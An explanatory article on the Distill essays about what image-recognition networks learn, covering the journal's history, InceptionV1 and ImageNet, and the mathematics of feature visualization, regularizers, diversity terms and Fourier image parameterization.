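# The Distill essays on what image networks learn, from Feature Visualization (2017) to Multimodal Neurons (2021)

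## The network, the journal and the shared terms

Between November 2017 and March 2021 a small group of researchers around Chris Olah published a series of long web essays about the inside of image-recognition networks. Such a network takes in a photograph and gives out a label, "Labrador retriever" for instance. No programmer writes the rules that lead from one to the other. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the labels come out mostly right, and the result is a program that works and that its own makers cannot read. Olah and his co-authors wanted to know what the units in the middle of it respond to: an edge, a patch of fur, a dog's snout, perhaps something for which people have no word. They worked first at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group at the time, and later at OpenAI. Their essays appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah edited. In order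 of appearance, with the month and the lead authors:

- Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (November 2017), *Feature Visualization*: how to make an image that drives a chosen unit hard.
- Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (March 2018), *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*: how to combine such images with estimates of what each unit contributed to a decision.
- Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and colleagues (July 2018), *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*: what changes when one describes the image by something other than its pixels.
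- Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (March 2019), *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, usually cited as *Activation Atlas*: a map of the combinations of units that real photographs switch on.
- Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (March 2020), *Zoom In*: the opening article of a set of nine on circuits, which are groups of units and the connections through which they compute something together. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* followed in April 2020 and *Curve Detectors*, with Nick Cammarata as first author, in June; the last of the nine date from 2021.
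- Goh, Olah and colleagues (March 2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*: the units of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

The basic technique, changing an image step by step until a unit responds strongly, predates the series. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had the core idea in 2009, and other groups refined it over the following years. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka used it to strengthen whatever a whole layer already responded to in a picture, which produced psychedelic images. They released the code as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew around it, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall in a Google blog post also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

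### From pixels to logits

The network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The networks in these essays are *convolutional*. They turn the grid of pixels into a second grid of numbers, the second into a third, and so on. Each intermediate grid is a hidden *layer*.

Each layer applies detectors to the layer below. A detector is a small set of weights, fixed after training, that covers a window of, say, 3 by 3 positions. At each position, the network multiplies every number in the window by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the detector's *activation* at that position. If the weights are positive on the left of the window and negative on the right, the activation is large wherever the picture changes from bright to dark from left to right, and zero over a blank wall. The network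 uses the same weights at every position, so the same edge produces the same activation in the corner as in the centre, each at its own position.

A layer runs hundreds of detectors in this way. After some layers, a *pooling* step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Each window takes in several windows from the layer below, so an activation deep in the network depends on a much larger patch of the photograph than one near the start. A late unit can therefore respond to a whole dog's head, although no single step covers more than a few positions.

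*Building Blocks* pictures a layer as a cube, with the x and y axes giving the position in the image and the z axis giving the detector. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 detectors has 100,352 activations. One cell of the cube, a single detector at a single position, is a *neuron*. A flat slice holding one detector's activations at all 196 positions is a *channel*, which can be shown as a heat map over the image. A column of 512 activations at one position is an *activation vector*, the layer's full response to that patch of the image.

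The essays don't always distinguish "neuron" from "channel." Distill's page for the circuits articles lists around 10,000 unique neurons in their main network. That figure makes sense only if "neuron" means channel, since one middle layer alone has ten times as many neurons when each position is counted separately. *Feature Visualization* states that its images captioned "neuron" usually show what activates the channel. Where the difference affects a result, it is worth checking which one is meant.

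Near its end, the network computes one score for each class, called a *logit*. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. The *softmax* then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. If the second logit drops to 0 while the others stay the same, the first probability rises to about 98%. A class can therefore gain probability with no new evidence in its favour, which is a good reason to measure effects on logits rather than probabilities.

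The other recurring piece of mathematics is the *gradient*, a list of rates of change. It relates a number that the network computes, say the logit for "streetcar", to a set of numbers on which it depends, say the activations of a middle layer. For each activation, the gradient gives how fast the logit would rise if that activation went up slightly and the others stayed the same. A computer finds all these rates in one backward pass, starting from the logit and working down through the layers. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, which shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. In the essays the weights are fixed, and the researchers take gradients with respect to the activations or the pixels. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev and his co-authors trace the whole family of techniques to the fact that the network is differentiable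 in its input, so one can adjust the picture, a little at a time, towards any property that one can measure inside the network. A gradient describes only small changes, and the essays' critics, and at times their authors, have discussed at length how far it holds for large ones.

### InceptionV1 and ImageNet

Most of the essays study InceptionV1, which the essays of 2017 and 2018 call GoogLeNet. Google researchers built the network, and it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. ImageNet is a large database of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The challenge version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images.

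The classes are quite specific ("fireboat", "carbonara", "great white shark") and leave out a lot. Carter and her co-authors observe in *Activation Atlas* that very few of them identify people, although people appear in a great many of the photographs. No training label corresponds to "person", so if a detector for people forms anyway, it is presumably because a person in the frame helps to predict "bow tie" or "basketball". The same goes for floppy ears and water. Hidden units of this sort interested the group most, and they are also the hardest to check, because there is no label for what they should respond to.

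InceptionV1 begins with a few plain convolutional layers, followed by nine larger blocks. Every essay on the network uses the blocks' names: mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. The digit goes up after each pooling step that shrinks the grid, and the letter gives the block's order among those with the same digit. Each block applies convolutions with several window sizes in parallel and stacks the resulting channels into one cube.

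Google Research's 2017 blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* describes a progression along these blocks from edges to textures, then patterns, parts of objects and finally objects. *Activation Atlas* gives a similar account for specific layers. It reports textures and simple patterns in mixed3b, things like eyes, leaves and water that many classes share in mixed4c, and something close to the classes themselves in mixed5b, the last block before the logits. Both accounts rest on people's descriptions of what they see in optimized images. They are probably right in outline, though later experiments examined how far such descriptions can be trusted.

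*Building Blocks* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and says that the reason for this is unknown. The network is therefore something of a favourable case. A method that gives clear pictures on InceptionV1 may give less clear ones on other networks, and the essays on InceptionV1 alone are not enough to show how large the difference would be.

### The remaining terms

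A *direction* is a weighted combination of channels, treated as a possible unit of meaning. Its strength in an image patch is the sum of the entries in the patch's activation vector, each multiplied by the matching weight. A single channel is a direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0. The calculation gives no reason to prefer single channels, and the question of whether they or some other set of directions are the better units to study recurs throughout the series.

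A *feature* is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle. Much of the difficulty lies in matching features in the image to neurons in the network.

A *dataset example* is a real photograph that strongly activates the unit under study. Researchers find dataset examples by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most. *Feature visualization* creates an artificial image by starting from random noise and adjusting it along the gradient until the chosen neuron, channel or direction responds strongly.

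*Attribution* is an estimate of how much one part of a network contributed to an output, or to a unit in a later layer. The group's usual method multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation, so a unit with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 is credited with adding 2 to the logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note in *Feature Visualization* that other writers had used many names for attribution, including "feature visualization", so older papers may use that term in a different sense.

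### Distill

The journal formally launched on 20 March 2017, though a few articles had already gone up. Its home page gives its years as 2016 to 2021. Carter and Olah (2017) announced it in *Distill*, a post on Google's research blog, with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research among the partners. They argued that scientists need explanations, notations and visualizations as much as discoveries, that traditional publications could not carry interactive diagrams, and that people who made such things got little academic credit for them. Carter and Olah were the founding editors, supported by a steering committee.

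Nielsen (2017), a member of that committee, wrote a launch post, also called *Distill*, in which he hoped for articles that would let readers change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once. He called this an aspiration, and the essays on image networks partly achieve it. In *Building Blocks*, a reader can hover over a channel and see a heat map of its activations on the photograph. Many of the diagrams come with notebooks, which are web pages of code that run at the press of a button, and the group released Lucid, the software library it used to make its images. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows an image for every channel of InceptionV1, so readers can judge whether the examples in the main text are typical.

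Distill's essays also went through unusually open peer review. According to the journal's instructions for authors, an author kept the article in a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where editors and reviewers wrote their comments. An editor first decided whether the submission looked like a fit, which took one to four weeks. Outside reviewers then had roughly one to three months to judge the quality of the communication, the scientific integrity and the contribution to the field. On publication the repository became public, including the reviews, and readers could raise further objections there.

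Olah and Carter edited a journal in which they also published. Its rules barred editors from any part in the review of their own papers and required an outside researcher to act as editor instead. Ian Goodfellow was the acting editor for *Feature Visualization*, Justin Gilmer for *Building Blocks* and Phillip Isola for *Activation Atlas*. Most reviewers stayed anonymous. Those who signed their reviews included Qiqi Yan and Guillaume Alain for *Building Blocks*, and David Bau, who had published his own method for measuring what hidden units detect, for *Activation Atlas*.

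Distill published the circuits articles under lighter rules, as a "thread", a growing collection of short pieces with critical comments from outsiders in between. Earlier authors in the thread decided what to admit, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. On the thread's page, Distill asks readers to treat the content as early, exploratory research. *Zoom In* and its successors have become some of the most influential pieces in the series, even though they were published on these terms.

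On 2 July 2021, four months after *Multimodal Neurons*, the editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) gives several reasons. The editors no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal. They had found that liberal institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, that conservative ones remained unmoved, and that authors were held back mainly by the labour and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that such articles demand. The editors were volunteers and had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, helping authors whose work they then had to judge. Critics had also said that Distill served to promote its editors. The editors thought their own articles were among the good things about the journal, but they had held several back to avoid appearing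 corrupt, and concluded that a structure with that effect was probably wrong. They recommended that authors publish on their own websites. Distill has not taken submissions since.

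## Feature Visualization, 2017

On 7 November 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, the first essay of the series. They built an image for each unit instead of relying on dataset examples, which leave one to guess what in the photographs activates the unit. Much of the essay is a survey, since other groups had already invented most of the techniques. In its abstract, *Feature Visualization* claims that remarkably simple methods gave images as good as the best then available, and that the main obstacle was often an optimization problem with a standard solution.

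### The procedure

Start with a trained network and leave its weights alone. Choose a unit, say channel 476 of mixed4a, and fill an image with random noise. Run the image through the network and read off the unit's activation. One backward pass then gives the gradient of that activation with respect to every number in the image. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and begin again with the new image. In symbols, with x_t for the image after t steps, a(x) for the activation and ε for the size of the step:

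$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

A color image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and each optimization step changes all of them at once. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, uses the older name *activation maximization*. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the same update rule.

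The procedure finds a local maximum of the activation, which may not be the highest. Starting from different noise is of limited help, because different starts often lead to similar images, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

### What to maximize

The quantity a(x) can be any number the network computes, and the essay lists five examples. In the notation below, x and y are the position, z is the channel, k is the class, and a colon means all values of that index.

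| Objective | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] |
| Channel | layer[:, :, z] |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]² |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] |
| Class probability | softmax[k] |

The neuron objective rewards a pattern at one position, while the channel objective rewards it at every position, so the optimizer repeats it across the whole image. Most of the essay's images use the channel objective. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, the gallery of all channels from mixed3a to mixed5b, notes that the mixed3a images are tilings of a small patch, and that from mixed4c on the patterns become complex enough that the neuron objective is often more helpful.

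DeepDream's objective is the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so large activations have more influence on how the image changes than small ones, which is how DeepDream exaggerates what is already in the image.

For the output classes there is a choice between the logit z_k and the probability p_k that the softmax makes of it. The logarithm of the probability splits into two parts:

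$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The softmax denominator grows with the evidence for every class, so an optimizer can raise the probability of "tiger cat" by removing evidence for "lynx" and "tabby". Olah and his co-authors cite this as the standard explanation for their finding that optimizing logits gave better-looking images. They also suggest that the softmax may simply be hard to optimize through. This is plausible because the derivative of p_k with respect to z_k is p_k(1 − p_k). With 1,000 classes and an image of noise, both p_k and its derivative start near 0.001. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes this difficulty. They tried it because it had helped in work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network), but it did no better than maximizing the raw probability. This slightly favours the standard explanation, though they leave the question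 open and judged the images by eye, without measuring their quality.

Nguyen and colleagues defend optimizing the probability instead of the logit. An image optimized for the logit of "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, perhaps even more strongly, because the animals look alike. To show what is peculiar to hartebeest, they recommend optimizing the softmax or its logarithm, and they would apply it within hidden layers as well. Olah and colleagues grant that probabilities can be a principled target if a strong model of natural images constrains the optimizer. Logits seem better suited to showing what counts as evidence for a class, and probabilities to showing what separates it from the others.

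### Why plain optimization gives noise

The procedure, run exactly as described, produces an unreadable picture full of fine patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. The literature calls these patterns "high-frequency", and the unit responds to them strongly. A notebook for Lucid repeats the experiment with channel 452 of mixed4b on an image of 64 by 64 pixels, up to step 2,048. Carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove the noise. After long optimization, some of what the channel detects in photographs usually appears, but the noise dominates. Nguyen and colleagues show the same for the output unit "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, an older classifier. The network classifies the finished image as a bell pepper, although no person would.

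"Feature Visualization" attributes much of the high-frequency noise in optimized images to pooling and *strided* convolutions, whose windows move two or more positions at a time and so shrink the grid. For example, a window three positions wide that moves two at a time covers positions 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Away from the border, every even position lies under two windows and every odd position under one. In the backward pass, each position collects a contribution from every window that covers it, so even positions tend to receive about twice the gradient of odd ones, whatever the image contains. In two dimensions, positions lie under four, two or one windows, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven, since only the largest activation in each neighbourhood passes any gradient back. Each optimization step adds a faint checkerboard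 to the image, and the pattern builds up over thousands of steps.

Olah and his co-authors say that they do not fully understand the noise, but they suspect it is closely linked to adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a slight change. The unit really does respond to the noisy image, so the image isn't an error of the method. Excluding it is a decision to focus on inputs that resemble those the network receives in use.

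### From no constraint to real photographs

To exclude the noise, researchers add a constraint, or *regularizer*, that favours some images over others. The usual way is to maximize a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images. *Feature Visualization* places regularizers on a line from weak to strong. At one end is optimization with no constraint. At the other end only real images are permitted, which amounts to searching a dataset. Weak constraints keep out misleading correlations but produce images that have less to do with the network's real use, while strong constraints produce realistic images but may let the misleading correlations back in. Three families of regularizers lie between the two ends.

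*Frequency penalties* suppress the fine patterns directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a total-variation penalty in 2015, which penalizes the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Other groups blurred the image slightly at every step. An image can be described as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, called its *Fourier* form, and blurring amounts to penalizing the finer waves more heavily. Real edges contain fine waves too, so these methods suppress edges along with the noise. In 2016 Tyka used a bilateral filter, which blurs flat areas but preserves edges, and this helps somewhat.

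*Transformation robustness* means optimizing for an image that still activates the unit after a small random change. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels, rotates it or rescales it, then computes the gradient on the changed version. Noise that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect, but a dog's snout still activates the unit after moving two pixels. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka had used such shifts, called *jitter*, in 2015. The essay reports that even small transformations work well, especially with a frequency penalty.

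In a Lucid tutorial, 512 steps of optimization for channel 476 of mixed4a reach a score of 2,420 without any transformation. The score falls to 1,853 with jitter of 2 pixels, and to 1,196 with padding, more jitter, rescaling by up to about 20% and rotation. This last image is legible, but it scores about half as much as the noisy image made without transformations. The figures are rough, because they come from single runs and the program scores the transformed image, but they suggest that much of the noisy image's activation depends on details that a slight shift destroys.

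Neither family of methods does much to improve the layout of the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues observe that such methods match only the local statistics of photographs. The image for "bell pepper" shows scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no complete pepper. It is unclear from the image whether the network has learned only the skin, which is enough to classify peppers, or whether it is easier for the optimizer to add another piece of skin than to assemble a pepper.

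*Learned priors* replace these rules of thumb with a model of what photographs look like. In 2016 Nguyen and several co-authors trained a *generator*, a second network that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture resembling ImageNet photographs. They then followed the gradient back through both networks and adjusted the code in place of the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big( a(G(h)) - R(h) \big)$$

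G(h) is the image the generator produces from the code h, and the penalty now applies to the code. The optimizer can reach only images that the generator can produce. The results are the most photorealistic of all, but it is also hardest to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. The images vary little, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that they look much like the nine photographs that activate the unit most, which puts the method near the dataset end of the spectrum.

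Around the same time, Gabriel Goh, later the first author of *Multimodal Neurons*, used the generator method to produce the images that open_nsfw, Yahoo's classifier for pornographic images, scored as *least* pornographic. The results showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, and Goh concluded that the training set had probably used such landscapes as its harmless examples. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, cites this as a human bias built into the model. Goh's explanation may well be right, but a generator trained on photographs favors images that resemble them, and the images alone cannot show how much of the result came from the generator and how much from the classifier.

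Offert concludes more generally that unconstrained optimization produces pictures that mean nothing to a person, so the regularizer that makes them readable is already an interpretation, made by the researcher before anyone looks at the result. This seems correct as far as it goes, and "Feature Visualization" describes the trade-off in similar terms. But this doesn't make the pictures arbitrary. A rule such as "the image must survive a shift of a few pixels" contains no information about dogs or wheels, so if a wheel appears, it must have come from the network. Offert's objection is stronger against learned priors, which do contain such information.

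### The published recipe

For their own images Olah and his co-authors relied mainly on transformation robustness. They combined it with a change in the way the program describes the image, by waves and decorrelated colours where the plain method uses pixels, so that each step spreads differently over coarse and fine detail. Unless a caption gives other settings, the program ran for 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each number separately, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it transformed the image in this order:

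1. pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges;
2. jitter it by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05;
4. rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
5. jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels;
6. crop the padding.

The notebooks mostly stop at 512 steps to save time. In one of them, the Lucid developers explain that its images look duller than the famous ones because the famous ones ran for longer. The vivid colours may therefore not reflect what the channel responds to.

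### Separating causes from correlates

The essay's main argument for optimization is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, one can't tell whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. An optimized image begins as noise, and the gradient adds only what raises the activation.

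"Feature Visualization" sets photographs beside optimized images for four channels of mixed4a. Koop (2021) reproduces them with their captions in the lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. The caption for channel 6 reads "Baseball—or stripes?" The photographs suggest a detector for baseballs, and the optimized image suggests stripes, presumably like those the stitching makes on the ball. Channel 240 could detect animal faces or only snouts, channel 453 clouds or fluffiness, and channel 492 buildings or the sky around them.

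If an optimized image of stripes without a baseball strongly activates channel 6, the channel doesn't need the baseball. The image doesn't show whether something quite different would activate the channel just as well, or which of the possible causes activates it in ordinary photographs. The words chosen to describe the image also depend on the viewer. Later experiments tested this with human subjects, and *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports that the images convey less causal understanding than researchers had thought.

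Optimization is also more flexible. It can show how an image would have to change for another neuron to respond as well, or how a feature forms during training, which a fixed collection of photographs cannot. But photographs show the whole range of a unit's responses, including the moderate ones, whereas optimization normally gives one extreme example.

### Several images for one channel

A single extreme example, even a genuine one, can mislead because a unit may respond to several kinds of image, called its *facets*. A dog detector should respond to a close-up of a face and to a whole dog from the side. To address this, Donglai Wei and colleagues (2015) clustered the activations of the training photographs and optimized an image for the centre of each cluster. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also sorted the training photographs into groups, and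 began each optimization from the average picture of one group. Olah and his co-authors judged that this second method had limited success.

Their own solution, which Mordvintsev originated, needs no photographs. The program optimizes several images at once and adds a *diversity term* to the objective, which rewards them for being different from one another. The measure of difference comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing a photograph in the manner of a painting. For each image the program computes a *Gram matrix*, a table with one row and one column for every channel in the layer:

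$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}[x,y,j]$$

The diversity term uses a table with one row and one column for each channel, so the table for mixed4a, which has 508 channels, is 508 by 508. The entry for channels i and j is large if the two are active at the same places. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so the table records which patterns occur together but not where. The optimizer therefore can't satisfy the diversity term by moving the same eye from the left of the image to the right.

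To compare images a and b, the program writes each table out as one long vector and scales it to length 1, which gives g_a and g_b. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 if the two tables are proportional. The diversity term D is the sum over all pairs of different images, with a minus sign:

$$D = - \sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

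The program maximizes a diversity term together with the ordinary objective. In the Lucid notebook for channel 9 of mixed5a, it optimizes four images in one run and gives the diversity term a weight of 100. The images show different kinds of balls.

Channel 143 of mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. The simple optimized image contains both eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves. They all show fur, so Feature Visualization concludes that the channel mostly detects fur texture. Photographs that activate the channel broadly confirm this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture are close to those of dog fur. This is the most careful reasoning in the essay, because it tests the revised interpretation against real photographs that could have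 contradicted it. The example also shows that a single image made with the full recipe can be misleading.

*Feature Visualization* lists faults in the method. The pressure to differ can put unrelated things, such as eyes, into the images. The variety may also be unnatural. For the ball channel, one would like footballs in one image and tennis balls in another, but the diverse images don't separate the kinds so neatly. Wei's clusters separate them better, although they may be less useful for predicting what the network does with unfamiliar data. Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody knows how different two images ought to be, or by which measure. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena (2018) took up the same idea and searched for a batch of images that all activate a unit strongly but are as distinct as possible. In another classifier, VGG-19, he found units in early layers whose response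 hardly changes with the phase of a pattern, which is roughly the position of its light and dark bands. The differences between the images can therefore be a finding about the unit.

The diverse images for channel 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. No broader description fits all of these, the way "fur" fits the dog heads. Feature Visualization takes such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

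### Adding and blending channels

If neurons work in combination, an image can be optimized to activate two of them. The simplest way is to maximize the sum of the two channel objectives, which is the same as optimizing a direction with equal weights on those channels and zero on the rest. Adding a black-and-white channel to a mosaic channel produced a black-and-white mosaic. *Feature Visualization* compares this to arithmetic with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

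The mosaic is an attractive example, but the scores in the notebooks are a reason for some caution. In one run with Lucid, the image for channel 111 of mixed4b, labelled "large fluffy" in a code comment, scores 791. The image for channel 476 of mixed4a, labelled "art", scores 1,147. The joint image scores 1,273 for the two together, well below the 1,938 they would total if neither interfered with the other. An image that ignored the fluffy channel would already score about 1,147, so the sum doesn't guarantee that both patterns are equally present. Checking this requires looking at the picture or, better, reading the two activations separately.

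*Interpolation* goes from one channel to another in stages. The example starts at channel 476 of mixed4a, the art channel, and ends at channel 460, which seems to respond to lizard eyes. In the Lucid notebook that builds it step by step, the program optimizes five images together. The first gets a weight of 1 on the art channel and 0 on the eye channel, the next 0.75 and 0.25, and so on to 0 and 1. In the second image, the art pattern begins to include round ovals.

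The sequence jumps about when animated, because each image grows from its own noise and puts its eyes in different places. Even five runs with identical objectives give five different layouts. To align the images, the program builds each one as the sum of its own part and several coarse parts shared with the others. Large shapes then tend to stay put while details change, and a yellow swirl in one corner turns into an eye. Rewarding neighbouring images for similar activations in mixed3b and mixed4a makes the sequence smoother still. The developers call this step a mostly aesthetic experiment, since each image is then no longer optimized only for its own objective. The smoothness of the published sequence therefore comes partly from the method, and is poor evidence that the network itself passes gradually from one concept to the other.

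"Feature Visualization" claims little for these experiments. It notes that hundreds of directions interact in a real image, and that almost nothing was known about how to select meaningful ones. It also reports that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons.

### Edges, textures, patterns, parts, objects

The best-known claim in Feature Visualization is that features progress from edges to objects through the network's layers. Its opening figure places edges in the first convolutional layer (conv2d0), textures in mixed3a, patterns in mixed4a, parts in mixed4b and mixed4c, and objects in mixed4d and mixed4e. The figure supports each stage with a handful of images.

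The remarks in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* cover every channel and are less tidy. Dogs' eyes and birds already appear among the patterns in mixed4a. Mixed4c, which the appendix recommends as the most rewarding layer to explore, has many wheel detectors and a channel for dogs on leashes. From mixed4d on, some channels respond to several unrelated things. In mixed4e, one responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which look alike, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. That layer still has texture detectors for ice cream, bread and cauliflower. The images become harder to read in mixed5a. Those for mixed5b are "mostly nonsensical collages", and its neurons no longer seem to match meaningful ideas.

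For single channels, the progression stops in mixed5b. Carter and her co-authors later looked at combinations of channels in the same layer and described it as close to the classes themselves. The problem may therefore lie more with the choice of single channels than with the layer.

*Feature Visualization* concludes that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and treats it as one building block among several, to be combined with other tools. The paper leaves three problems for later work: how neurons interact, which units are the most meaningful to look at, and how to show all the facets of a feature together.

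## Choosing the coordinates of an image, 2017 to 2018

A program that optimizes an image has to store it as a list of numbers, which need not be pixel values. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert stored their images as waves and mixed colours. This leaves the network and the objective unchanged but alters how far each optimization step moves the image in each direction, which is called *preconditioning*. In the contributor notes, they call the section on this method "likely" the biggest technical contribution of the work.

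The idea grew out of a trick for making DeepDream images. Blurring the image slightly at every step lets the coarse shapes catch up with the fine noise, but it takes many steps. In a 2016 notebook that izgzhen (2018) copied as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, Mordvintsev strengthened the coarse part of the gradient instead of blurring the image. His program splits the gradient into five bands, from fine detail to broad patches, scales each band to the same average strength and adds them back together. Ten steps at each of three image sizes produced a smooth picture within seconds. Olah later recast the trick as gradient descent with an adaptive step size in different coordinates, and he and Mordvintsev tried several ways of describing an image.

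### What a change of coordinates does to a step

Write the image as x = Az, where z is the new list of numbers and A is a fixed matrix that turns it into pixels. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. A step of size ε in z therefore moves the image as follows:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon A^T g \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon A A^T g$$

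Plain gradient ascent on the pixels would have moved x by εg. The new step still goes uphill, because for small ε it raises the activation by about ε times the squared length of Aᵀg. If A is invertible, Aᵀg is zero only where g is zero, so the climb can end at the same images as before. But for an image network, the objective has a great many local maxima, and each has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting images from which the optimizer ends up there. New coordinates change these basins, so the same starting image can lead to a different maximum.

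Two neighbouring pixels show the effect. If the gradient is (1, 0), brightening the first pixel raises the activation, and changing the second has no effect. Plain ascent brightens only the first pixel, which leaves an edge between the two. If the pair is instead described by its common brightness and its difference, with the brightness scaled to count twice as much, the matrix AAᵀ has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, and the step becomes (2.5, 1.5). Both pixels brighten, and the edge is weaker relative to the step.

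For a whole image, the new numbers are the strengths of waves. An image 224 pixels wide can hold waves that rise and fall once across its width, twice, and so on up to 112 times, where light and dark pixels alternate. This count is the wave's frequency, f. The program multiplies each wave's stored strength by 1/f before it adds the waves up. This factor acts twice in a step, once when the gradient passes back from the image to the stored strengths, z, and again when the change in z passes forward to the image. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with f = 100 therefore changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with f = 1 if the gradient is equally strong for both.

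The published images come from Adam, though, which divides the gradient of each number in z by that gradient's typical size. This cancels the factor from the backward pass and leaves the one from the forward pass, so the finer wave moves only about 100 times more slowly. The ratio is approximate because Adam takes shorter steps when a gradient keeps changing sign. Random jitter probably causes such sign changes for fine waves, since a shift of a pixel or two turns their crests into troughs. This may partly explain why the new coordinates and the random transformations work better together than either alone.

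Without the factor 1/f, switching to waves would change nothing under plain gradient ascent, because AAᵀ would be a constant multiple of the identity matrix. Under Adam, even unscaled waves change the result, because Adam evens out the steps wave by wave instead of pixel by pixel.

*Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) carries over two further details from Lucid. The average brightness has frequency zero, which would give it an infinite factor, so the program gives it the same factor as the broadest wave. A sigmoid function then squeezes every value to between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid is not linear, the formula above describes the picture just before this step, and pixels close to black or white change more slowly than the formula implies.

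### Why waves, and which colours

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Olah and his co-authors suggest that a good first guess for the coordinates is a set in which photographs show no such correlations and in which every number varies equally, a form known as *whitened* data. Waves remove the correlations between positions as long as these are the same everywhere in the picture. Take a row of n pixels, each measured from its average, and let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels that lie d apart. If X_j is the strength of wave j, the average product of two strengths over many photographs is

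$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_j \overline{X_k}\big] = \sum_{d} c(d)\, e^{-2\pi i j d/n} \; \sum_{q} e^{2\pi i (k-j) q/n}$$

The last sum adds up points spaced evenly around a circle, which cancel unless j = k, so different waves are uncorrelated. This is only approximately true in real photographs, because a photograph's left edge does not continue into its right edge. The footnote in *Feature Visualization* describes the waves as independent, which is too strong. A sharp edge within an image consists of many waves whose crests meet at one place, so their positions are closely related even though the waves are uncorrelated.

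In natural images the power of a wave, its squared strength, falls off as 1/f², so its strength falls off as 1/f. Dividing out the factor 1/f therefore leaves numbers of about the same size. When z is white, the covariance matrix of the images x = Az is AAᵀ, the same matrix that multiplies the gradient in the step. Plain ascent in these coordinates therefore spreads the gradient at each pixel over the other pixels in proportion to how they vary with it in photographs. The only information about photographs that enters this way is the slope of one curve and a small table for the colours, which seems too little to explain how a dog could appear in the picture.

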